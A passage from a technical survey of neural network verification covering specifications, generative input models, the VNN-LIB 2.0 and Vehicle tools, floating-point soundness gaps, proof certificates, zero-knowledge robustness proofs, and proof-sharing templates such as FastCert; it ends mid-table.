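There is a general argument that this problem is unavoidable. Developers train a network when they have many examples of a task but no procedure for doing it. A formal specification would state the task exactly, and anyone who could write one could write an ordinary program instead. So wherever learning is useful, there is no specification to verify the network against. Bollig's remark about dog pictures is a short version of this argument. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the belief behind it as a long-standing consensus in machine learning, but they reject it.

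A task can have an exact definition even when nobody knows a good procedure for doing it. Anyone can define what it means to factor a 600-digit number, and can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Many control tasks are similar. "Stay on the road" has an exact meaning in metres, even if no one can write the best steering program. With ACAS Xu, the designers already had a procedure, in the form of a working lookup table, and trained the networks to save memory.

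A perception component can have an exact safety specification if the rule is partial, although the argument is right that full correctness can't be specified. "Whatever the image, never command a speed above 30 km/h" is exact, because the set of all possible images is easy to define, and the rule applies to any network that outputs a speed. Cordeiro and colleagues offer robustness as a counterexample to the claim that learned components have no specifications. Robustness has an exact formula, and a network can't learn it from data alone, since it covers inputs that aren't in the data. The counterexample refutes the claim, but robustness is a modest property on which to base the case for specifications.

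However, making a rule partial doesn't always help. Suppose engineers weaken "stop for every pedestrian" to "never accelerate when a pedestrian is within ten metres". The new rule is less strict about the output, but the set of images it applies to is still undefined. They could also require the whole car to stop two metres short of any obstacle, and work back to what the perception network must deliver, perhaps a distance estimate that is off by at most one metre. That target for the output is exact, but to prove that the network meets it, they would still need the set of all images taken at each distance.

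So specifications mainly lack a definition of the inputs. People can often define the inputs to a control network, but usually not the inputs to a network that processes camera images. For a general AI system that takes any text as input, even the required output is often hard to define.

### A generative model in place of the images

One way round the missing set is to let a second network produce the images. A generative model g takes the state s of the system, such as the position of an aircraft, together with a few extra numbers z that account for variation, and outputs an image. The undefined set P becomes

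{ g(s, z) : s in S, z in Z },

where S and Z are simple ranges. A verifier can then treat g followed by the controller f as a single network whose only inputs are s and z. There are few inputs instead of thousands, and the ones in s have physical meaning, so safety becomes a rule about positions again.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to an aircraft that taxies by camera. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training images, in this case small pictures of a runway. With the GAN supplying the controller's input images, the verifier proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states.

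This proof covers only images that the GAN can produce. To test how much that leaves out, the same study measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. This check is useful but covers only a sample of real images. Proving that the generator covers every real image would require a definition of the real images, and the study uses a generator because nobody has such a definition.

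*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, but adds that failures are informative, because a person can look at the counterexample image and decide whether the controller made a mistake or the generator produced something unrealistic. A successful proof provides no image to check. If the generator never produces rain, the verifier cannot find a counterexample that contains it, so the proof can succeed even if the controller fails in rain.

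Generators can also produce too much variation. A GAN takes its variation from random noise z, so a range such as "all z between −0.08 and 0.08" doesn't correspond to any known range of weather or light. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that this noise also disturbs parts of the background irrelevant to control. With the same verification tool, the computed range of the system's future states was 2 to 637 times larger with a GAN than with a deterministic model. But a deterministic model generates only one image for each state, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out real variation.

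Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, try to keep the variation but make each number in z a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the lighting, so that the proof covers a known set of conditions. Their model reproduces images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. They tested their verification procedure on two versions of an emergency braking system. On the greyscale version, which uses an existing GAN, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved, and their procedure resolved the whole state space. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, they used their own model and resolved over 80% of the state space.

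"Resolved" includes the regions where Akinwande and colleagues found a failure, so 80% isn't the share they proved safe. They also say the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. They trained the model on simulated camera images, so any difference between the simulator and a real road adds to the error.

Every controller that uses the same camera in the same surroundings can share a generator, so the specification is reusable within those limits. A new runway or lens requires a new generator and new evidence that the generator is faithful. In terms of the five premises, the input set now has an exact definition, but only because the uncertainty has moved into the environment model.

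### VNN-LIB 2.0

Even a specification with well-defined inputs is of little use elsewhere if two verifiers read it differently. The standard format, VNN-LIB, long had this problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four defects of version 1.0:

- It had no formal grammar, and developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants.
- It allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one file first, and then verified a file that nobody would deploy.
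- It gave no way to state which type of number the verifier should use.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem. Without one, nobody could prove that a verifier handles the format correctly.

It was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line robustness formula took a couple of thousand lines to write out for a classifier of small images.

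In version 2.0, a query declares each network's inputs and outputs, with their number type and dimensions, and then sets conditions on them. As before, the query doesn't name a model, and it still works after a developer restructures the model or exports it again. A query can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, which lets a verifier transfer some of its results from one to the other. A query can also set conditions on values inside a network, but it must then use the names that the model file gives those values, which makes it less portable.

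The harder problem is that a VNN-LIB query is incomplete without a model, and the models come in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics either. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence, and for other operations it refers readers to software libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. The format also keeps changing.

Roy and colleagues handle this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything a model format must define before a query has a meaning, above all the exact mathematical function each model computes. VNN-LIB 2.0 takes these definitions as given and adds its own. When ONNX changes, somebody has to update the network theory, but the query language stays the same. The team also formalised the standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to make sure it is consistent.

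This design is sensible, but it relies on definitions that are still missing. Until someone supplies them, two verifiers can both follow VNN-LIB 2.0 exactly and still treat the same network as computing different functions. A group formed in 2024 is writing a semantics for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Adoption has been quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools handled most of these and fell back on version 1.0 for the rest. The organisers hope to drop the old version next year. They also now interpret input sets strictly, so a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside it to allow for rounding. This in effect enlarged the set, so one tool could prove a property while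 another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

Version 2.0 can't check what the numbers mean. The network in the car example doesn't receive metres. Its inputs are scaled from the range −4 to 4 down to the range 0 to 1, so the condition |x| ≤ 3.25 becomes

0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625.

If a developer trains a new controller with inputs scaled to between −1 and 1 and reuses the old query, the verifier will accept it because the dimensions and number types match. But on the new scale, the old query's limits correspond to positions between 0.375 and 3.625 metres on one side of the road. The verifier would check no positions on the other side, and nothing in the query would show that they were missing.

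### Vehicle

People reason about safety in metres, but verifiers work on scaled numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and their co-authors call this difference the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, is a language in which a user writes the safety rule once, in metres, along with the function that does the scaling. A developer can then change the scaling by editing that function, without changing the safety rule.

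Vehicle turns this single text into an objective for training the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement of the rule for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by people. Without such a tool, developers write the rule three times and have to judge informally whether the versions agree. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness.

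The training objective turns the rule into a number that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. For the car, this could be the amount by which |c + 2x − y| exceeds 1.25. Training to reduce this number makes the network more likely to satisfy the rule but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the result. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the training objective and the verifier's queries express the same property, but they have no such proof for the export to proof assistants.

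In the proof assistant, the user proves a theorem of the form

for every function f, if f satisfies the rule, then the system with f in it is safe.

The theorem is reusable because it is stated "for every function" and doesn't mention any particular network. If the controller is replaced, only the rule has to be checked again, and the argument about wind and positions still holds. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file it verified. If retraining changes the file, the proof assistant rejects the combined proof until the verifier has checked the new version.

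The first version exported only to Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) adds three more proof assistants, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves the car safe in all four. It also proves in Rocq that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, using a continuous-time model. So far, only the Agda and Rocq versions include the fingerprint check.

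The drawback is that the proof depends on programs the proof assistant can't inspect. The proof assistant accepts Vehicle's report that the network satisfies the rule, and an error in Vehicle's translation could make the rule in the proof differ from the one the verifier checked. Daggitt and colleagues consider such an error unlikely because the language is small, and argue that loading a realistic network into a proof assistant is impractical anyway.

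Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can, so it rejects nonlinear rules with an explanation. It also connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a similar language that doesn't handle scaling or training. Neither tool provides the missing set of pedestrian images. According to the 2024 paper on Vehicle, the method doesn't easily apply to computer vision or language, where nobody has clear criteria for a correct answer.

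## Does a proof about the network hold for the software that runs?

The verifiers described so far treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after almost every step. A proof carries over to the program only if rounding can't change the answer that the property is about.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most machine-learning software stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation with about seven significant digits. The format includes every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it includes only the even ones. When a processor adds 1 to 16,777,216 it has to round, and under the usual rule it gets 16,777,216 again. The result of a three-term sum therefore depends on the order:

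(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

A node in a network may add thousands of terms, and neither its formula nor the ONNX file specifies the order. A GPU divides the sum among parallel units and combines their partial results, sometimes in a different order on each run. The order can also change when a developer installs another library or feeds the network ten images at a time instead of one. The computed values of functions such as tanh and the exponential also vary, because mathematical libraries approximate them differently.

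Rounding can make software violate even an easily proved property of the mathematical function it implements. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the program returns a smaller value, 0.93749994, for an input about 0.000003 larger.

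In most networks, such small errors rarely matter. Manino and colleagues translated two groups of VNN-COMP problems into C programs and reran the counterexamples the competing tools had found. For 206 of the 208 refuted properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They had no similar test for the properties the tools had proved, since no number of runs can confirm a proof. Rounding is also more likely to invalidate a proof than to change the result of a typical run, because the proof has to hold even at the inputs where the two best scores are closest.

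### Networks that pass verification and then misbehave

Two 2021 studies, described in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), showed that an attacker could exploit this gap. Jia and Rinard used numerical error to defeat robustness claims that a verifier had proved, but their attack worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precision. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on, so those verifiers were wrong even about the exact network.

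Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practically sound if the bounds contain every result that the deployed program can produce. To test for practical soundness, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. With the same weights, one version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten, again with the same weights.

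Szász and colleagues then ran ten set-ups of eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on these networks. All ten missed the fault that depended on precision. Six missed a fault that depended on the order of addition. The other four caught it, which the researchers attribute to luck because those methods offer no guarantee either. All ten also missed a harder version of that fault, although it appeared in none of the eight environments they tried.

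These networks were designed to fail this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks do. The result matters most to a buyer who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. But Szász and colleagues also cite Shanmugavelu and others (2025), who got wrong answers from ordinary networks just by changing the order of operations.

The verifier has to follow the program's own steps. Running it in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because that would only describe the exact network more accurately. Suppose the verifier computes intervals in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. For (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, the addition gives a range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and the subtraction then gives a range from 0 to 2. This range contains both the exact result, 1, and the program's result, 0. If the verifier does the subtraction first, its range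 contains only 1, so it leaves out the program's result.

Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval bounds hold for the program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and may fail otherwise. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier needs an order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce one, and they suspect that finding one is NP-hard in general. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary.

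There is a cruder method that doesn't require knowing the order, which is to leave a margin. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. If a program adds up n products in any order, a textbook result limits the total error (barring overflow and underflow) to

nu/(1 − nu) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the limit on the rounding error is about 0.003. If no score can be off by more than that, a proof that the winning score leads by more than 0.006 guarantees that it also wins in the program, whatever order the program adds the products in. With 16-bit numbers, u is about 0.0005 and the limit rises to about 48, which is useless for a sum that can't exceed 50. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify the errors of earlier ones, so the limit may exceed any margin a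 verifier can prove.

### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code instead of the mathematical network. General-purpose software verifiers already reason about floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so in principle a developer could translate a network into C and run a verifier on the code. Manino and colleagues tested this approach with eight verifiers on 912 small C programs, 450 known to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

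On average, a verifier gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Most of the errors were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, reported that ten unsafe programs were safe.

The verifiers did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. On 296 VNN-COMP problems about controllers with only a few hundred nodes each, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven verifiers solved none. Mathematical libraries caused part of the difficulty. Supplying the source code of one such library eliminated nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on programs that use mathematical functions, though some other tools got worse.

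These tools analyze the software that runs, but they can't yet handle networks of useful size, and progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the problems with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none. An earlier version had given 295 wrong verdicts because of a mistake in one of its algorithms, which nobody had noticed until the first edition of this benchmark appeared.

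### Certificates

A hidden mistake like that one is a reason not to rely on a verifier's verdict alone. Proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, because it is a large program full of optimisations. Checking a certificate that the verifier produces for each result is easier. When the result is that no counterexample exists, the certificate must contain a proof that none can exist.

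For linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma provides such a record. Take

x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + 6y ≥ 15.

Written another way, both 4 − x − 2y and 3x + 6y − 15 must be at least zero. Multiplying the first expression by 3 and adding the second cancels x and y and leaves −3. A sum of numbers that are at least zero can't be −3, so no x and y satisfy both inequalities. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 3 and 1. Anyone can check it with one multiplication and one addition, without knowing how it was found. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

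A ReLU network needs one such record for each linear case into which the verifier splits it. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) with inputs between 0 and 1, the claim was that y never exceeds 1.5. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

1 − x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, y − 1.5 ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ − y = 0.

Adding the four left-hand sides gives −0.5, so this case contains no counterexample. The other case works the same way with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. The certificate is a tree with one split and, on each branch, four multipliers all equal to 1.

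The verifier Marabou can write such trees for real networks. It solves the linear part of each case with the simplex method, a standard algorithm that also produces the multipliers. The checker confirms that every split covers all possibilities, then does the multiplication and addition for each final case, without needing any of Marabou's search strategies.

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so its verdicts could be wrong. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. The team proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the original question has no counterexample, so it could not accept a false proof of the kind that Zombori and colleagues provoked.

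They tried it on 456 certificates about two networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions (137 ReLU nodes) and one that steers a robot (32 nodes). It accepted all of them.

| Average time per question | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof should be much faster than finding it. This is true of the C++ checker, but the verified checker takes more than four times as long as the search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and simple data structures, and expect better data structures to help. The test was also an easy one, because they left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, for which it can't yet produce a proof of this form.

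A certificate is easy to transfer to another organisation, which can check it on any computer without having to trust the verifier. But the certificate applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed program.

### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

Exporting a network, like rounding, can make the verified version differ from the one that runs. Developers usually build a network in PyTorch, export it to a file and give that file to a verifier. The export tool may record only the operations of one run and miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs, in which case the verifier proves a property of the wrong function.

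*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same graph of basic operations to train, run and verify a network. The system is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and each operation has an exact mathematical definition.

The graph can be evaluated with different kinds of numbers. Real numbers give the exact function, and intervals give bounds. For 32-bit arithmetic, TorchLean includes a bit-level model of the floating-point standard, with infinities and signed zeros. George and colleagues proved in Lean that the model's core operations give the correctly rounded exact result, as long as nothing overflows. They also proved that their interval bounds contain the true values and that the system computes derivatives correctly for supported graphs. Other programs can search for tighter bounds, which count as proved only once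 Lean has checked them.

Several things remain outside these proofs:

- Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which its logic can't inspect.
- GPU code and chip makers' libraries, which may add numbers in an order that varies.
- The match between the bit-level model and the actual processor.
- An external program that computes bounds for functions such as the exponential.

Where George and colleagues have only tested that such a part agrees with its definition, they record the agreement as an assumption. Readers can then see that the proof depends on this agreement, which is still unproved.

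Computing without the fast built-in arithmetic is much slower. One stage in the design of a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The team therefore used the built-in arithmetic for a test on 30 robustness questions about handwritten digits. Lean's own methods proved at most 6 of the 30, and those proofs depend on trusting that arithmetic. An outside GPU program found bounds good enough for 13, but Lean still has to check those results.

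TorchLean is therefore far from providing a complete proof about a network running on a GPU. It does make reuse easier, because a developer who changes the GPU code can see which assumption to test again and can keep the theorems about the graph.

### Checking a guarantee without seeing the weights

An outsider needs the network's weights to check an ordinary certificate. A company may refuse to share them because they are valuable, and a hospital may refuse because they could reveal patients' data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove a network's local robustness.

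The owner first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then runs CROWN, the bound propagation method, commits to every intermediate result, and produces a cryptographic proof that the committed numbers satisfy all of CROWN's equations. The outsider checks the proof against the input, the permitted change and the network's layout, all of which are public. Forging a proof would take an infeasible amount of computation.

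The hard step is proving that CROWN's straight lines enclose the activation function across the whole range, since a range contains infinitely many points. For a ReLU, it is enough that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the range and the lower line passes through the origin with slope 0 or 1. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, Zhong and colleagues found a test that checks each line at no more than four points: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line.

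| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits, three layers, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Handwritten digits, four layers, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits, four layers, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

*Averages for one robustness question.*

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as earlier systems of this kind could handle. Plain CROWN takes about 0.44 seconds for the four-layer ReLU network, so secrecy makes the proof roughly 500 times slower. Zhong and colleagues timed their proofs with simpler versions of the protocols that don't hide everything, and they estimate that full secrecy would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

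Cryptographic proofs of this kind work with whole numbers, so PANDA replaces each weight with a rounded integer. The guarantee covers this integer version, but the owner may be running a floating-point one. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved. The team tested only those claims, so the tests couldn't show whether PANDA also accepts claims that CROWN would reject. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival system called Azkaban provably accounts for the rounding, but its proofs are larger and take longer to generate.

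An outsider learns that the committed network is robust around one input, but not that the company's service uses that network. To show that it does, the company would have to prove separately that each answer came from the committed weights. Other researchers are working on such proofs.

### Which changes of platform require a new proof

A proof over the real numbers that makes no allowance for rounding doesn't strictly cover any floating-point platform, including the original one. A developer who wants to move a network to another machine therefore needs either a proof with a margin for rounding or a proof that follows the program's arithmetic step by step, and these differ in how well they can be reused on other machines.

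| Change | Proof with a margin for rounding | Proof that follows the program's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| New processor, same operations in the same order, precision and rounding | Still valid | Still valid |
| New order of addition, for instance after a change of library or batch size | Still valid if the margin covers every order | New proof |
| Higher precision | Still valid | New proof |
| Lower precision | Recompute the error limit; new proof if it exceeds the margin | New proof |
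| New approximation of tanh or the exponential | Still valid if the new library's error fits the margin | New proof if the network uses the function |

The first row is safe because the floating-point standard fixes the result of each addition and multiplication, so two processors that follow it get identical results from the same sequence of operations. The compiler that translates the code for the new processor must keep that sequence, but some compilers rearrange sums to make them faster.

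A proof about the 32-bit program may not hold when the program runs at higher precision. Higher precision brings the program closer to the exact network, but the proof doesn't cover the exact network. One of the networks that Szász and colleagues altered worked normally in 32-bit arithmetic and failed in 64-bit.

If the proof has a margin, most of these changes require only recalculating the error limit, which takes far less work than searching for a proof again. Converting the weights to small integers is a bigger change because it replaces the network itself.

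## Can one proof answer several questions about the same network?

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a network's answer for an image of a handwritten digit stays the same when an attacker changes any four pixels to any values. The image has 784 pixels, so there are about 16 billion sets of four, and each set is a separate question for a verifier. For five pixels there are 2.4 trillion. Only the allowed inputs differ between these questions, while the weights, property and arithmetic stay the same, so starting each proof from scratch seems wasteful.

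### Large questions that cover small ones

The simplest kind of reuse needs no new technique. If a network's answer stays the same when pixels 1, 2 and 3 vary freely, it also stays the same when only pixels 1 and 2 vary. A proof about a larger set of pixels therefore also covers every smaller set within it.

Take an image of seven pixels, any two of which may change. There are 21 pairs, but seven questions are enough if each lets three pixels vary:

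{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Mathematicians call a collection of triples a covering design if every pair lies inside at least one of them. Larger sets require fewer questions but loosen the bounds, so the verifier fails more often and has to break the failed sets into smaller ones. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that chooses its coverings more cleverly than its predecessor, Calzone. On images it proved robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

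*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions further. Its method can fix the position of one changed pixel and let the other four be anywhere. Every set of five has a first pixel, so 784 such questions cover all 2.4 trillion sets. When a question is too hard, the verifier fixes another pixel and tries again. For five pixels, the method proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool.

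### Proof templates

Even a good covering leaves tens of thousands of questions to answer about one image, and proof templates reduce the computation each one needs. The network from the earlier examples shows how. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. Prove one question. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, intervals show that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.2, so y is at most 0.4.
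2. Widen the intermediate region for as long as the rest of the proof still works. Both nodes can go up to 0.75, because their sum is then at most 1.5. The template is the square in which h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.75.
3. Compare later questions with the template. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.7. This is inside the square, so the claim holds and the verifier can stop without computing y.

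The two input sets in this example have no point in common, yet one proof serves both.

Bound propagation guarantees that the region computed for the new question contains every value the network can reach at that layer. If that region lies inside the template, so do all those values. The verifier has already proved that every point in the template leads to an acceptable output, so the method is sound. How the template was found doesn't matter, as long as the proof about it is sound. That proof covers only the later layers and one property, so the template can't be used for an image of another class, where the property is different.

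A failed match adds little work. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1, h₁ can reach 1, which is outside the square, so the match fails. The verifier then continues as usual and finds that y is at most 1.

### The early results

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced templates of this kind. One of its tests checked whether an attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering a 2 × 2-pixel patch. A 28 × 28-pixel image has 729 positions for the patch, so each image needs 729 proofs.

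Fischer and colleagues built the template from a different question, in which every pixel may change by a small amount. They searched for the largest amount for which the verifier could still complete the proof, took the ranges at a chosen layer, and rescaled them to be as wide as the rest of the proof allowed. A patch question lets four pixels change completely, so it isn't a special case of this one. But deeper in the network, the patch regions often lie inside the region from the other question. In one classifier, 61% of them did after one layer and 83% after five. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this happens because the computed regions become less precise with depth and the network gradually discards details that don't affect the class.

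On handwritten digits, one template at each of two layers matched 94% of the patches and cut the verification time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Four templates per layer raised the match rate to 95% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than without templates. For small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, templates made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only about 34% of patches matched a template. This is partly because the verifier could prove only 42% to 46% of the patches, and a template can't match a patch that the verifier can't prove.

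Fischer and colleagues also tried reusing templates across images. They created up to 25 templates per digit and layer from training images, and these matched up to 65% of the regions around new test images. The largest time saving was only about 17%, from simpler templates that matched slightly less often.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, object that building templates from training images takes hours and ignores the images the developer wants to verify. Their tool, BaVerLy, proves several of those images robust together. Joining them at the input would hardly work, since even the two most similar digits in the test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. BaVerLy analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, joins the regions there and uses an exact solver for the remaining layers. If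 the joint proof fails, BaVerLy uses the solver's result to identify one suspect image, then removes it and checks it alone. BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

### When a template pays for itself

The early tests used at most about a thousand questions per image and a few hand-picked settings. Das and colleagues set out to find where templates stop working. They start from a formula for the speed-up:

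speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, and ρ is the match rate, the share of questions that fall inside a template. The overhead c is the time spent building templates and comparing regions with them, as a fraction of the time needed to verify everything without templates. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long to verify.

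In a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1, each match saves five sevenths of the work on that question.

- With a match rate of 0.8, the speed-up is 1 / (1.1 − 0.571), or about 1.89.
- With a match rate of 0.05, it is 1 / (1.1 − 0.036), or about 0.94, so the template slows verification down.
- The break-even point is where the savings equal the overhead, at a match rate of 0.1 × 7/5 = 0.14.

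Even if every question matched a template and templates added no computation, the speed-up could not exceed 3.5, because the verifier still has to compute the first two layers. Moving the template deeper usually raises the match rate but leaves less computation to skip. At layer 5, a match rate of 0.95 would give a speed-up of only 1.21.

### Why some networks resist sharing

The reason is the unstable nodes, which could be either on or off for the inputs considered. If a node's computed range for some question runs from −1 to 2, a template that contains this range must also extend below and above zero at that node. Every node that is unstable for any question a template covers is therefore unstable in the template too.

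Suppose a layer has 200 nodes, and each of ten questions has 20 unstable nodes. If the same 20 are unstable every time, a template for all ten questions has only those 20 unstable nodes. If each question has a different 20, the template has 200, even though no single question was hard. Its bounds would be very loose, so the verifier will probably fail to prove anything about it. Making many narrow templates instead doesn't help much, because the verifier has to build each one and compare questions with it.

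Das and colleagues measure this with "jointly stable neurons". This is the percentage of a layer's nodes that are stable in at least p percent of the questions, where p is chosen in advance. At p = 100, it includes only nodes that are stable in every question. If the percentage falls steeply as p rises, the unstable nodes differ from question to question, and a template that covers most of the questions has to include many unstable nodes.

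To test the measure, they used six training methods to train networks with the same layout (seven layers of 200 nodes) on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. For 100 images per network, they generated questions about changes to up to 30 random pixels, about patches and, for the digits, about small rotations. In the first layer, joint stability mostly fell quickly and few questions matched. Deeper layers had higher joint stability and more matches.

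Two of the CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, with high joint stability but hardly any matches in their early layers. Two regions can have the same unstable nodes and still have ranges that don't fit inside each other. High joint stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a template will work, and low joint stability is more useful as a sign that it may not.

Because these networks differed only in their data and training, the comparison also shows how training affects reuse. Match rates were low for ordinary training and for PGD training, which searches for the most harmful change to each example and trains on the result. They were generally higher for methods that include computed bounds in the training objective. These methods train a network to keep its intermediate values steady when the input changes, which also makes the regions of different questions more alike. But rates varied among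 these methods. At layer 2 of the digit networks, one reached about 80% and another less than 60%.

### FastCert

No single setting suits all of these networks, so Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tests whether templates are worthwhile before using them. For each image, it samples 200 questions and tries one, two or four templates at each candidate layer. It keeps a layer only if the estimated match rate exceeds the break-even point. If no layer qualifies, it verifies without templates.

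They compared FastCert with the earlier fixed policy, which always puts one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. The questions came from Calzone and CoVerD, which often let many more pixels vary than the three the attacker may change. They used 75,000 questions for each of ten images, or 750,000 per network. They ran twelve networks with each source of questions and each of two ways of computing regions, plain intervals and a tighter method called DeepZ, for a total of 48 set-ups.

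The table gives the speed relative to using no templates, for Calzone's questions and DeepZ.

| Training | Digits, fixed policy | Digits, FastCert | CIFAR-10, fixed policy | CIFAR-10, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CURE (several kinds of change) | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Patch defence, medium network | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
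| Patch defence, large network | 1.91 | 2.10 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Patch defence, convolutional network | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

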